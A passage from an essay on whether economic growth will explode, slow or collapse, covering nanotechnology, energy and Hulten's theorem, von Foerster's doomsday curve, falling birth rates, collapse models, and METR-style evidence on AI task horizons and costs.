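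Work on atomic precision has advanced further where it has nearer-term uses. Australian physicists mentioned in the 2006 chapter placed single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal, and by 2025 a company that grew out of their work was building small quantum processors this way. The biological route has also advanced. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, the material Drexler proposed in 1981 for the first molecular machines. But neither placing a few atoms in silicon nor designing a protein comes close to building a factory that can make other factories.

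Experts disagree about how long the rest would take. Open Philanthropy asked five of them. Drexler and fellow advocate Chris Phoenix thought a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on a route, while the other three expected it to take longer. Nobody was running a focused research programme at the time. Even a working prototype might not lead quickly to a full-size factory, because its builders would have to debug and redesign along the way. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* says the time this would take "cannot be estimated with any certainty".

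In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson accepts that full nanotechnology is physically possible. He guesses that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, with no noticeable acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. He sees no argument for a sudden arrival. A finished nanofactory might double in hours, but slower, cruder versions could appear over many decades before it, each improving industry a little. Those who expect nanotechnology sooner may be assuming help from other advances. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, for example, places it after advanced AI and robot factories.

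### Storrs Hall and the missing energy

Storrs Hall also uses energy to explain slow growth since the 1970s. From 1800 to the late 1970s, energy use per American grew by about 2% a year, a trend he calls the Henry Adams curve. Energy use per American has fallen since 1978. Over roughly the same period, American productivity growth dropped to less than half its earlier rate. Works in Progress estimates that if the old trends had continued, Americans would now use three times as much energy and live about twice as well.

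The best part of Storrs Hall's case in *Where Is My Flying Car?* is about which predictions came true. Science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century were often right about computers and communications, which need little power, but flying cars and cheap space travel, which need a great deal, never arrived. He blames heavy regulation and hostility to nuclear power more than a shortage of ideas. If he is right, abundant energy would make possible whole industries that nobody has yet tried to run at scale, as well as cutting household bills.

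The timing fits his explanation, but it also fits others. Energy demand usually grows more slowly when incomes do, and the oil shocks of the 1970s gave people a reason to save fuel.

Fusion, the best-known candidate for abundant energy, is still experimental. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California hit a target with 2.05 megajoules of laser energy and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. In 2025 it reached 8.6 megajoules, but the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. As of 2025, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, planned to produce net energy from its reactor in 2027. The international ITER project does not expect to begin research operations until 2034. Even a working reactor would have to become cheap, and nearly free fuel would not be enough because most of the cost would be in the plant.

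Fission has the same difficulty today. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion and opened seven years late. Developers of smaller reactors hope to cut costs by repeating one design many times. China has run a small high-temperature reactor commercially since December 2023, and in 2025 Ontario approved four 300-megawatt reactors for about 21 billion Canadian dollars. The Ontario reactors would not be much cheaper than Vogtle per unit of capacity, so the savings have yet to appear.

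Solar power has become cheap. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, to around 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to the research group Ember, solar generation doubled in the three years to 2024 and reached about 7% of the world's electricity. A panel generates as much energy as it took to make within roughly a year, and then runs for decades.

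Doubling in three years means growing 26% a year, close to the threshold for explosive growth. World output kept growing at about 3%. The comparison is not quite fair to Storrs Hall, because much of the new solar power replaced or supplemented other sources without making energy as a whole abundant. Still, one sector can grow this fast with little visible effect on world output.

### Hulten's theorem

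Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article uses a tractor to explain why. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement to one of them usually makes the tractor only slightly better. Each further improvement to the same part helps less.

The economist Charles Hulten gave the idea an exact form in 1978. For small changes in an efficient, competitive economy:

percentage rise in output ≈ percentage rise in the sector's productivity × (the sector's sales / GDP)

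If energy sales are 7% of GDP and energy firms become 10% more productive, total output rises by 0.7%. The 7% includes sales to other firms as well as to households, because cheaper electricity also makes steel and bread cheaper.

The formula seems to leave out how much people depend on an industry. If a supermarket chain closed, shoppers could go to another one, whereas very little works without electricity. Yet if the chain and the electricity industry had equal sales, then by the formula equal improvements in them would be equally valuable, and equal small setbacks would be equally harmful.

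David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi explained the difference in 2019. Hulten's formula is accurate for small changes in productivity, but a large change alters the share it uses. If other inputs are poor substitutes for electricity, a shortage raises its price so much that people spend a larger share of income on it, and each further loss does more damage. As electricity becomes abundant, that share falls and further gains add less to output. Baqaee and Farhi estimated that this effect tripled the damage the 1970s oil shocks did to world output.

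The table applies both ideas to an energy sector with a 7% share. The first column of results holds the share constant, as Hulten's formula does for small changes. The second lets it change with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and the third with fixed proportions.

| Productivity of the energy sector | Constant share | Elasticity 0.5 | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times higher | +17% | +10% | +7% |
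| Twice as high | +5% | +4% | +4% |
| Half as high | −5% | −6% | −7% |
| One tenth as high | −15% | −25% | −39% |

The columns barely differ for small changes, but for large ones, losing energy does much more harm than gaining it does good. The harm from a blackout is therefore a poor measure of what fusion would add.

Storrs Hall's claim does badly on this test. If energy has a weight of 7%, tripling it would raise output by about 8%, but the growth he says is missing would have doubled living standards. Energy would need a weight of about 63% to explain that. If a shortage did more harm than energy's share suggests, the share should have risen. American spending on energy did climb above 13% of GDP around 1981, but it was back to about 6% by the late 1990s. For most of the period since 1978, energy does not seem to have been holding back the rest of the economy.

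His better reply is that these shares cover only what people already buy, so they leave out fuel for products that don't exist, such as flying cars. In one famous case, people found enormous new uses for an energy source.

### Would the shares have picked out coal?

An economist in 1700 who judged technologies by their share of income would have dismissed coal. British pits produced about 3 million tons that year, worth perhaps five shillings a ton at the pithead, or £750,000 in all. Gregory King estimated England's national income at £43.5 million for 1688, so coal mining accounted for less than 2% of income. Hulten's formula with a constant share implies that making miners ten times as productive would have raised output by 4%.

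Energy's share of the economy looks far larger if it includes food for workers, fodder for horses and wood for fires, as it should in an economy that ran on muscle. In their 1956 study of English builders' living costs, Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins used a typical budget with 80% for food and drink and 7.5% for fuel and light. The share for the whole economy must have been lower, because rich people spent less of their income on food. If it was about half, which is only a guess, and the elasticity was 0.5, making all energy ten times cheaper would have multiplied output by 2.3. The same improvement today would increase output by about 10%.

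David Stern and Astrid Kander (2012) fitted a model of this kind to two centuries of Swedish data. They found an elasticity below one and concluded that the growing supply of energy was a major cause of Swedish growth before about 1950. After that, technology that made workers more productive mattered more. On this account, energy's share is small today because energy became abundant, so today's share understates how much energy once mattered.

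In a related argument, the historian E. A. Wrigley says that before coal, nearly all heat and muscle power came from plants, so an economy could use no more energy than its fields and forests captured each year. He calculates that replacing England's coal with firewood would have required about a third of the country's land in 1800 and more than all of it by 1850.

Other historians think coal followed growth instead of causing it. Gregory Clark and David Jacks (2007) found that coal output rose during the Industrial Revolution mainly because demand rose, not because mining improved, and that the same expansion could have happened before 1760. Nicholas Crafts (2004) calculated that steam power contributed little to British growth until about 1830. Joel Mokyr stresses the spread of useful scientific knowledge, and others point to Parliament's control over the Crown after 1688. China also had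 coal, and Wrigley's own figures show that coal already supplied about half of all energy used in England and Wales, including food and fodder, in 1700.

These objections make it hard to believe that coal alone started the Industrial Revolution, but they do not show that the revolution could have continued for long without coal. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke compared European cities by their distance from coalfields and found that coal strongly affected city size from 1800 onwards. They estimated that it explains at least 60% of the growth in city populations between 1750 and 1900. Ideas and institutions seem to better explain when growth accelerated, while coal seems to better explain where industry grew and how large it became.

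The broad energy share of about half would not have helped an economist in 1700 to pick out coal either. Most of that spending was on food, so it would have suggested better farming. Coal's importance grew because its uses changed. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful steam engine in 1712, and later engines let coal do work that had needed horses, water or people. Coal first replaced firewood, which was a small part of the budget, and later replaced muscle, which was a large part. Early engines also burned coal to pump water out of coal mines, which helped miners dig more of it.

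### When factories build factories

Coal's history suggests that a product's small share of the economy is a safe guide to how much it could matter when the product will keep roughly its present uses and plays little part in its own production. Cheap electricity could gain new uses, as Storrs Hall hopes, but somebody would have to invent them first. It is further from playing a large part in its own production, because energy is only one of many things that go into a power station.

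A short calculation shows why the second condition matters. Suppose a product accounts for a fraction *a* of the cost of making more of itself. If producers find a way to cut the cost by 1%, the product also becomes a cheaper ingredient in its own production, which cuts the cost by a further *a*%, and so on. The total saving is

1% × (1 + a + a² + …) = 1% / (1 − a)

A 1% saving grows to 1.1% if energy makes up a tenth of the cost of new power stations, and to 10% if machines make up 90% of the cost of new machines. As this share, *a*, approaches one, the multiplier on the initial saving grows without limit, and the number of machines can grow as fast as they can copy themselves. Hulten's formula does not capture this, because it compares output before and after a change and leaves out how the stock of machines builds up over time.

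A factory that made all its own parts with almost no human help would be close to that extreme. Manufacturing's present share of the economy would then be a poor guide to its future share. A commenter on *Coming soon (or not)* overlooks this when he argues that nanotechnology would give the economy a single modest boost, because manufacturing capital is about 5% of American GDP. Another commenter replies that the same factories would also make cheap solar panels, spacecraft, medical sensors and better computers. The second commenter has the stronger argument about the size of manufacturing.

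But these factories would still leave human labor scarce. With Erdil and Besiroglu's weight of 0.3 for capital, free buildings and machines would raise output only once, by a factor of 1.4 if capital and labor are used in fixed proportions, or 2 if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Yeast copies itself within hours, but it has not transformed the economy because it makes only more yeast and a few other products. Self-copying factories could make far more kinds of products, but growth would keep accelerating only if they made something that does people's jobs.

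Drexler's factories could supply part of it. He calculated that computers built this way could perform 10^16 instructions a second on one watt of power, roughly ten times Erdil and Besiroglu's best guess for a human brain. The factories could probably build robot bodies too, but they would not supply the software a robot needs to teach a class or repair a roof.

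## The view that the era ends in slowdown or collapse

The present era could end because growth slows or reverses, not only because AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology or cheap energy speeds it up. Some of the evidence for a slowdown or reversal comes from the same accelerating curves that lead other people to expect an explosion in growth. The best known of those curves has already failed because growth slowed.

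### Von Foerster's doomsday

Biologists often assume that crowding slows the growth of a population, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people might be an exception. People can talk to each other and form coalitions, so a larger population may cope better with hazards and therefore grow faster. The three researchers assumed that the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the number of people. They then fitted a curve of that kind to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

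N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time, and the formula divides by zero at that date.

The fraction .87 puts the date in mid-November 2026. Von Foerster and colleagues chose Friday the 13th, which would also be von Foerster's 115th birthday, according to news.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*. The exact day was a joke, since their margin of error was five and a half years either way. They were serious about the fit, which had a typical error of only 7%. They calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30.

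In 1975, 51.87 years remained. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 49.9, and dividing 179 billion by 49.9 gives about 3.6 billion people. In 2020, 6.87 years remained, and the same calculation gives 27 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
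| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For more than 30 years, the real population exceeded the formula's prediction. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it was still higher in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says the population fell below the prediction starting around 1993, and that the formula had been more accurate than most demographers through the 1970s and 1980s.

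The growth rate had started falling much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% in 1968, by Roodman's figures. The formula implies annual growth of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which was 1.7% in 1968 and would not have reached 2.1% until about 1980. For 25 years after growth stopped accelerating, someone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was doing well. Anyone who extrapolates gross world product should probably watch growth rates for the same reason.

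Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer quoted by news.at, says that falling death rates, especially among children, caused most of the rapid population growth of recent centuries. Once most children survive, further falls in child mortality can add little growth. Parents also began to have fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had urged people to halve the birth rate, and it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

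Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) summarises an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who thinks the mathematicians mistook a feature of their own time for a permanent law. He imagines someone in 200 BCE extending the Neolithic trend. That person would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

The date has since passed. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) mainly reported that growth had not kept accelerating. But Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the model with data up to 2023 and moved the date at which population becomes infinite to 2030. A fit that covers three centuries probably gives the last few decades too little weight to reflect the slowdown in growth.

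### Why a curve that runs to infinity can also point down

Roodman's median forecast date for an explosion was 2047, but he was not certain that one would happen. He concluded that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and that the human future might be an explosion, an implosion or some mixture of the two.

A small example shows how one feedback can work in both directions. Let Y be the size of the economy compared with today's, and suppose that

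growth rate = 3% × √Y − 1%

The first term is the benefit of size, since a larger economy has more people working on new ideas. The second is a steady loss, as buildings decay and skills disappear. Both numbers are invented. At today's size the economy grows by 2% a year, and at four times today's size it grows by 5%. But if a disaster cut it to a sixteenth of today's size, it would shrink by 0.25% a year at first, and then faster. The threshold between growth and shrinkage is one ninth of today's size. An economy that grew by 2% a year at any size would have no such threshold and would recover from any fall.

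History supports the upward half of this picture more than the downward half. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but the survivors kept most of their knowledge and had more land each. Wages rose, and the population recovered within about two centuries. If growth depends mainly on knowledge, and knowledge outlives the people who found it, a fall in output does less to stop growth than the equation implies.

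Running out of natural resources could also cause a decline. In the simple model, output goes to infinity because nothing runs out. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that if economic activity can also change the supply of natural resources, the infinities disappear and "explosion can lead to implosion".

Fast growth makes this worse. Suppose the world has enough of some essential material for 200 years at today's rate of use, and that use grows in step with the economy. The material would last 81 years if the economy grew at 2% a year, but only 16 years at 30%. Doubling the supply would add 30 years in the first case and less than three in the second, so an economy growing at 30% would have very little time to find a substitute.

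The weak assumption is that resource use grows as fast as output. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it or switch to something else. An explosion driven by better technology would also speed up the search for substitutes. Roodman's result shows that an implosion can follow an explosion, but its probability depends mostly on whether people find substitutes faster than they deplete resources.

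In a 2001 paper, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted accelerating curves to world population, economic output and stock market indices. The curves all reached infinity around 2052, give or take ten years. In physics, an infinite answer often means that a material is about to change state and that the old equation will stop applying. They therefore took 2052 as roughly when one regime of growth would give way to another. Since population growth had peaked around 1970, they thought the change had already begun.

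That reading of the curve was better than von Foerster's, but it is much harder to refute. A "new regime" could mean stagnation, collapse, or growth driven by machines, so the 2052 date is little help to a forecaster deciding which to prepare for.

### Slowdown when the number of researchers stops growing

The case for a slowdown doesn't need a curve that runs to infinity. It follows from semi-endogenous growth theory, which Chad Jones developed in the 1990s and which many economists now treat as standard. A simple version, which builds in the growing difficulty of finding ideas, is

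growth rate of technology = c × researchers / technology^3.1

where c is a constant. The exponent is one divided by 0.32, the number Erdil and Besiroglu use for the response of technology to research. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year, as it did in the United States for most of the 20th century, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.32 × 4.3%, or about 1.4% a year. The growth in researchers just offsets the growing difficulty of research.

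If the number of researchers stays constant, technology still improves, but more slowly each decade. Every case in the table starts from growth of 1.4%, and the cases differ only in what happens to the number of researchers afterwards. In the simplest models, income per person rises in proportion to technology.

| Number of researchers | Technology growth after 50 years | Technology after 100 years, compared with today | Eventual limit |
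|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 4.3% a year | 1.4% a year | 4.0 times | None |
| Stays constant | 0.4% | 1.7 times | None, but growth approaches zero |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.3% | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |

The last row is a rough version of a result from Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Growth theorists had nearly always assumed that population would grow or stay constant. If population shrinks forever in Jones's model, people only ever do a finite amount of research, so technology approaches a ceiling and living standards stop rising while the population slowly vanishes. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". He also found that a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate may be unable to escape it, even by later adopting the best available policy.

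Total output does worse than income per person. In the example, the population and the number of researchers both shrink by 1% a year. After a century, income per person is 50% higher, but only 37% as many people are alive, so GWP is 44% lower than today. This decline doesn't require a disaster, and most people would be better off than their grandparents.

Recent birth figures make the assumption of a shrinking population fairly realistic. A population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. In its 2024 revision, the United Nations estimated a world average of 2.25, less than half the early-1960s figure, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. South Korea recorded 0.75 in 2024. World population is still growing, and the United Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

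World population is projected to peak in 2084, but populations will decline earlier in many of the countries that do the most research. China's has been shrinking since 2022, and Japan's is falling by 0.77% a year. Moving more people into research would only delay the effect of this decline.

Today's birth rates may not last either. Nautilus describes how Birchenall, as a joke about extrapolation, applied Japan's rate of decline to the whole world and announced that the last people would disappear on 5 May 3108. Governments might find a policy that raises birth rates, or groups that have large families might become a larger part of the population. Demographers who project a century ahead assume that neither happens on a large scale, and nobody's projections in 1960 were good enough to justify much confidence in today's.

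A smaller population has an economic advantage because each person gets a larger share of land and other natural resources. Eden and Kuruc, in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, call the net effect on income one of the oldest open questions in economics. But more land per person gives a one-off gain, while fewer researchers mean fewer ideas in every later year, so the advantage seems more likely to soften a slowdown than to prevent one.

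### A pause that ended before

World population growth may have slowed like this in antiquity. Widdowson's *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?* reviews work by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues, who found that population up to 500 BCE followed a different accelerating curve, which would have reached infinity around 39 BCE. Instead, growth flattened for about a thousand years and then picked up again. A curve fitted only to the data up to 2000 BCE would have reached infinity earlier, around 1107 BCE.

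On this account, 2026 is at least the third date on which an accelerating population should have become infinite. Widdowson concludes that the present slowdown could last as long as a millennium, and that it need not be permanent, because the last one wasn't. The early figures are the sort that Garfinkel found unreliable, so the exact dates deserve little trust. Still, anyone who believes in the smooth curve because of ancient data must also accept that the same data contain a very long interruption.

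Widdowson also gives a reason why a pause might never end. When Europeans arrived in Australia, its people had lived in isolation for tens of thousands of years, and their stone tools had changed little for thousands of years. He suggests that the size of an isolated territory limits both its population and its technology, and that the whole Earth may now be approaching a similar limit. His model, however, implies that the planet is probably just large enough for people to escape this limit by reaching space. Australia alone is weak evidence about a planet with eight billion people, near-universal schooling and instant communication.

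### The Limits to Growth

A slowdown could leave everyone comfortable, whereas a collapse means a fast and severe fall in output or population. The best-known model of a global collapse is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book that sold 10 million copies and was written for the Club of Rome, an informal group concerned with global problems. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) explains how World3 works.

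The World3 model tracks population, farming, industry, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. It treats each as a stock, an amount that can rise or fall. Births and deaths change the population, while investment and wear change the number of factories. Industry draws down a fixed supply of non-renewable resources. About 150 equations link the stocks. For example, health services affect how long people live, which affects how many people need food.

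In the standard run, resources run out by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food production and population all fall steeply. If the modellers double the initial resources, industry grows larger and produces so much pollution that the fall still comes, a few decades later. The economy passes the level it can sustain and then drops because damage builds up for years before it affects growth.

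Critics attacked nearly every part of this approach. Nordhaus, who later tested American data for signs of a growth explosion, wrote a harsh review of it. World3 treats coal, copper and diamonds as one substance, and it has no prices, so scarcity doesn't push people to switch materials as it does in real markets. The modellers had to supply more than 400 constants and starting values, many of them little better than guesses, and did not analyse how errors in them would affect the result. The article's author rebuilt the model line by line and came to think it was "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

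Defenders reply that the world has stayed close to the model's path. Graham Turner found a close match for 1970 to 2000. In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four of the book's scenarios and found that two fitted best. One had doubled resources and ended in collapse, while the other assumed rapid technological progress and ended in a much milder decline. In 2024, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's constants to fit recent data, and their version still peaked and collapsed, with industrial output starting to fall in the 2020s.

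These comparisons are weaker evidence than they first appear. Scenarios with and without a collapse can both match the data up to the present and differ only afterwards, so a good match doesn't help forecast a collapse. Nebel and colleagues warn that their adjusted model is valid only for the rising part of the curve, since social and economic relationships would change during a collapse.

A 2026 study, summarised in Britské listy's *Nový matematický scénář připouští pád globální populace po roce 2064* (2026), has a similar limitation, because its result depends almost entirely on one assumption. The study shows that world population could halve by 2064 if the number of people the Earth can support suddenly fell to about two billion. It presents this as an illustration and finds no sign of a collapse on the present path.

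### Estimates of the danger

Another way to estimate the chance of collapse is to add up the risks from particular dangers. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or some other permanent disaster. AI accounts for more than half of that risk. His estimates for the other dangers, which include 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, add up to about 9%.

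Ord's figures cover only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers. A nuclear war that halved world output for a century would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt, so the chance of a severe fall in output could be well above 9% even without AI. The figures are also his personal judgements, which he reached by studying each danger. He made little use of the growth record except as a reminder of how quickly human power has increased.

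Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, tries to infer a collapse more directly from the growth record. He argues that the Industrial Revolution required at least six improbable steps and began the last phase of human existence. He compares growth since 1700 to a cancer, which also starts after several rare events and then grows until it kills its host. He expects economic growth to halt in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after the invention of artificial superintelligence if the invention leads to a growth explosion.

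Waste heat gives some support for the 400-year limit. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If use grew by 2.3% a year for 400 years, it would rise almost 9,000-fold, and the waste heat would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Growth in energy use on Earth must therefore stop sooner than the size of the galaxy would suggest. But like the galactic limits, this calculation doesn't imply a collapse.

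Naudé also relies on the doomsday argument, which treats each person's place in the sequence of all humans who will ever live as random. If 60 billion people have been born so far, there is a 95% chance that they make up more than a twentieth of the total, which would then be less than 1.2 trillion. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, objects that how long humanity has left depends on future birth rates and can be anything from thousands to millions of years. With a range that wide, the argument adds almost nothing to a forecast for this century.

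### What the history of collapse can show

Societies have collapsed many times, and archaeologists have proposed many causes. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a society's rapid loss of established complexity, including specialised jobs, central government and trade. Roman reviews the main explanations and finds a problem with each.

| Proposed cause | Example | Roman's objection |
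|---|---|---|
| Lack of resources | Exhausted soil among the Maya | Societies build much of their administration to deal with shortages, so scarcity tends to make them more complex first |
| Invasion or rivalry | Germanic invasions of the Roman Empire | Most societies have already survived many enemies |
| Natural disaster or disease | Eruptions and earthquakes in Minoan Crete | Disasters rarely reach far enough, and the Minoans had lived through earlier earthquakes |
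| Conflict between classes | Arnold Toynbee's account of Rome, where a creative elite stopped solving problems and only gave orders | Such conflict exists in every society |

All four objections are that the supposed cause was also present in societies that didn't collapse, or in the same society for centuries before it collapsed. Roman thinks collapse comes from several pressures that strengthen one another. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, takes a similar view in Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), a report on a conference in Vienna to mark von Foerster's date. He points out that centuries of political turmoil, economic trouble and military defeat came before the apparently sudden fall of the Western Roman Empire in 476.

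If that is right, historians can describe how a society becomes fragile but can't easily predict when it will collapse. The cases are also regional, so they don't give a rate of collapse for the whole world. When Rome's western provinces collapsed, the eastern empire lasted nearly a thousand more years and China was barely affected. Today's economy is closely connected, so help would arrive faster after a local disaster, but a shortage of fuel or food could also spread much further.

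The modern growth record has no global collapse to extrapolate from. The worst year for the world economy since the Second World War was 2020, when output fell by about 3%, and it passed its previous level the next year. This record is more reassuring about ordinary shocks such as recessions than about the worst ones, because people can only study histories they survive, and nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. A high estimate of the chance of collapse may still be correct, but it has to be based on evidence about pathogens, weapons or the climate.

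A slowdown needs no such addition. Population growth has been falling for almost 60 years, and under the standard theory of growth, technological progress should slow as a result if people continue to do all the research. Like Davidson, Alexander (2019, *1960*) blames the shortage of new researchers for the end of the old acceleration. The theory could be wrong, and new schools and universities in poor countries may hide the effect for decades. But births will not supply enough researchers to keep technology growing at 1.4% a year. That rate requires about five times as many researchers, or machines that do as much, by the mid-2060s, and eight times as many by the mid-2070s.

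## What direct evidence about AI adds to the growth record

Machines that could do research would make up for the missing researchers, and since 2025 there has been much more evidence about whether AI systems can. It comes from tests of the systems and from the companies that build them, so it can favour AI over its rivals in a way that output figures for 1400 or 1820 cannot. For AI to be the next transformative technology, four things would have to be true:

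- AI systems can do most of the tasks in research and production.
- They can do them for less than people cost.
- They speed up research, including research on AI.
- The gains reach the rest of the economy.

A finding supports the claim that AI is about to transform the economy only if it is more likely when that claim is true than when AI is an ordinary new technology. Ordinary technologies also improve quickly and sell well, as smartphones did, so an impressive result can be weak evidence.

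### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. Its researchers time people on a set of mostly software tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and h is the model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

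Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Between those releases, the horizon doubled every four to five months on average.

The horizon is much shorter if the work has to be reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply that b is about 0.58. At 99% success, the same curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That estimate is too far from the data to trust, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right nearly every time.

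METR's tasks also became too easy for the best models. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the 95% range for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next round of tests, which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did badly where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

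Others doubt the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early progress somewhat less impressive, but the recent gains all lie in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

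In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He also finds the tasks unrealistic, because a computer can score them all, mistakes rarely have consequences, and they involve no other people. If the human times are all wrong by a similar factor, the horizons are wrong but the doubling time is still right. The unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem, because models could keep improving at them without improving as much at ordinary work.

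Computer chips also improved exponentially for decades, and economic growth did not speed up. The time-horizon trend is somewhat better evidence than the improvement in chips, because it concerns whole tasks that people do for a living. Still, the trend seems no more than two or three times as likely if AI is about to transform the economy as if it is not.

### Messier work

Google and OpenAI have published how often their agents, AI systems that work through tasks on their own, succeed at real research tasks. From these figures, Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project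 may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, which Naam thinks is growing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports that from March to October, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%.

Both can be true. If we fit the type of curve METR uses to those four percentages alone, the task length at which agents succeed 23% of the time rises from about 3 hours to about 14, while the length at which they succeed 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This rough calculation suggests that agents became much better at long tasks they still often fail, but hardly more reliable on short ones. That improvement is more useful to a company that can check the results and try again than to a hospital or an airline.

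Success also varies by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

Open-ended research is harder still for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they fit METR's findings about judgement.

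Mathematics is the exception. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in the field. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has reportedly shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a claim. If the claim holds up, AI can make major discoveries where a computer can verify the answer, which would be very surprising for an ordinary technology. In most research and most jobs, a computer can't verify the answer this way.

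### What the work costs

METR has also compared how much the same progress costs when people make it and when AI systems do. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that contestants needed about 16 hours of work to cut the training time by 1%, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast entry.

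The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best models were cost-effective for small improvements, but people were cheaper beyond a few thousand dollars. These results come from one contest, which cannot represent all research and which began after most of the easy gains had been made.

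In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The daily amount would buy 16 hours of a person's time at METR's rate. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Its researchers clearly value the agents, since the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep them for three months, although nobody had to make the trade. These figures describe an expensive tool for very well-paid people, whereas the growth models require machine workers that cost less than ordinary employees.

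### Whether AI speeds up AI research

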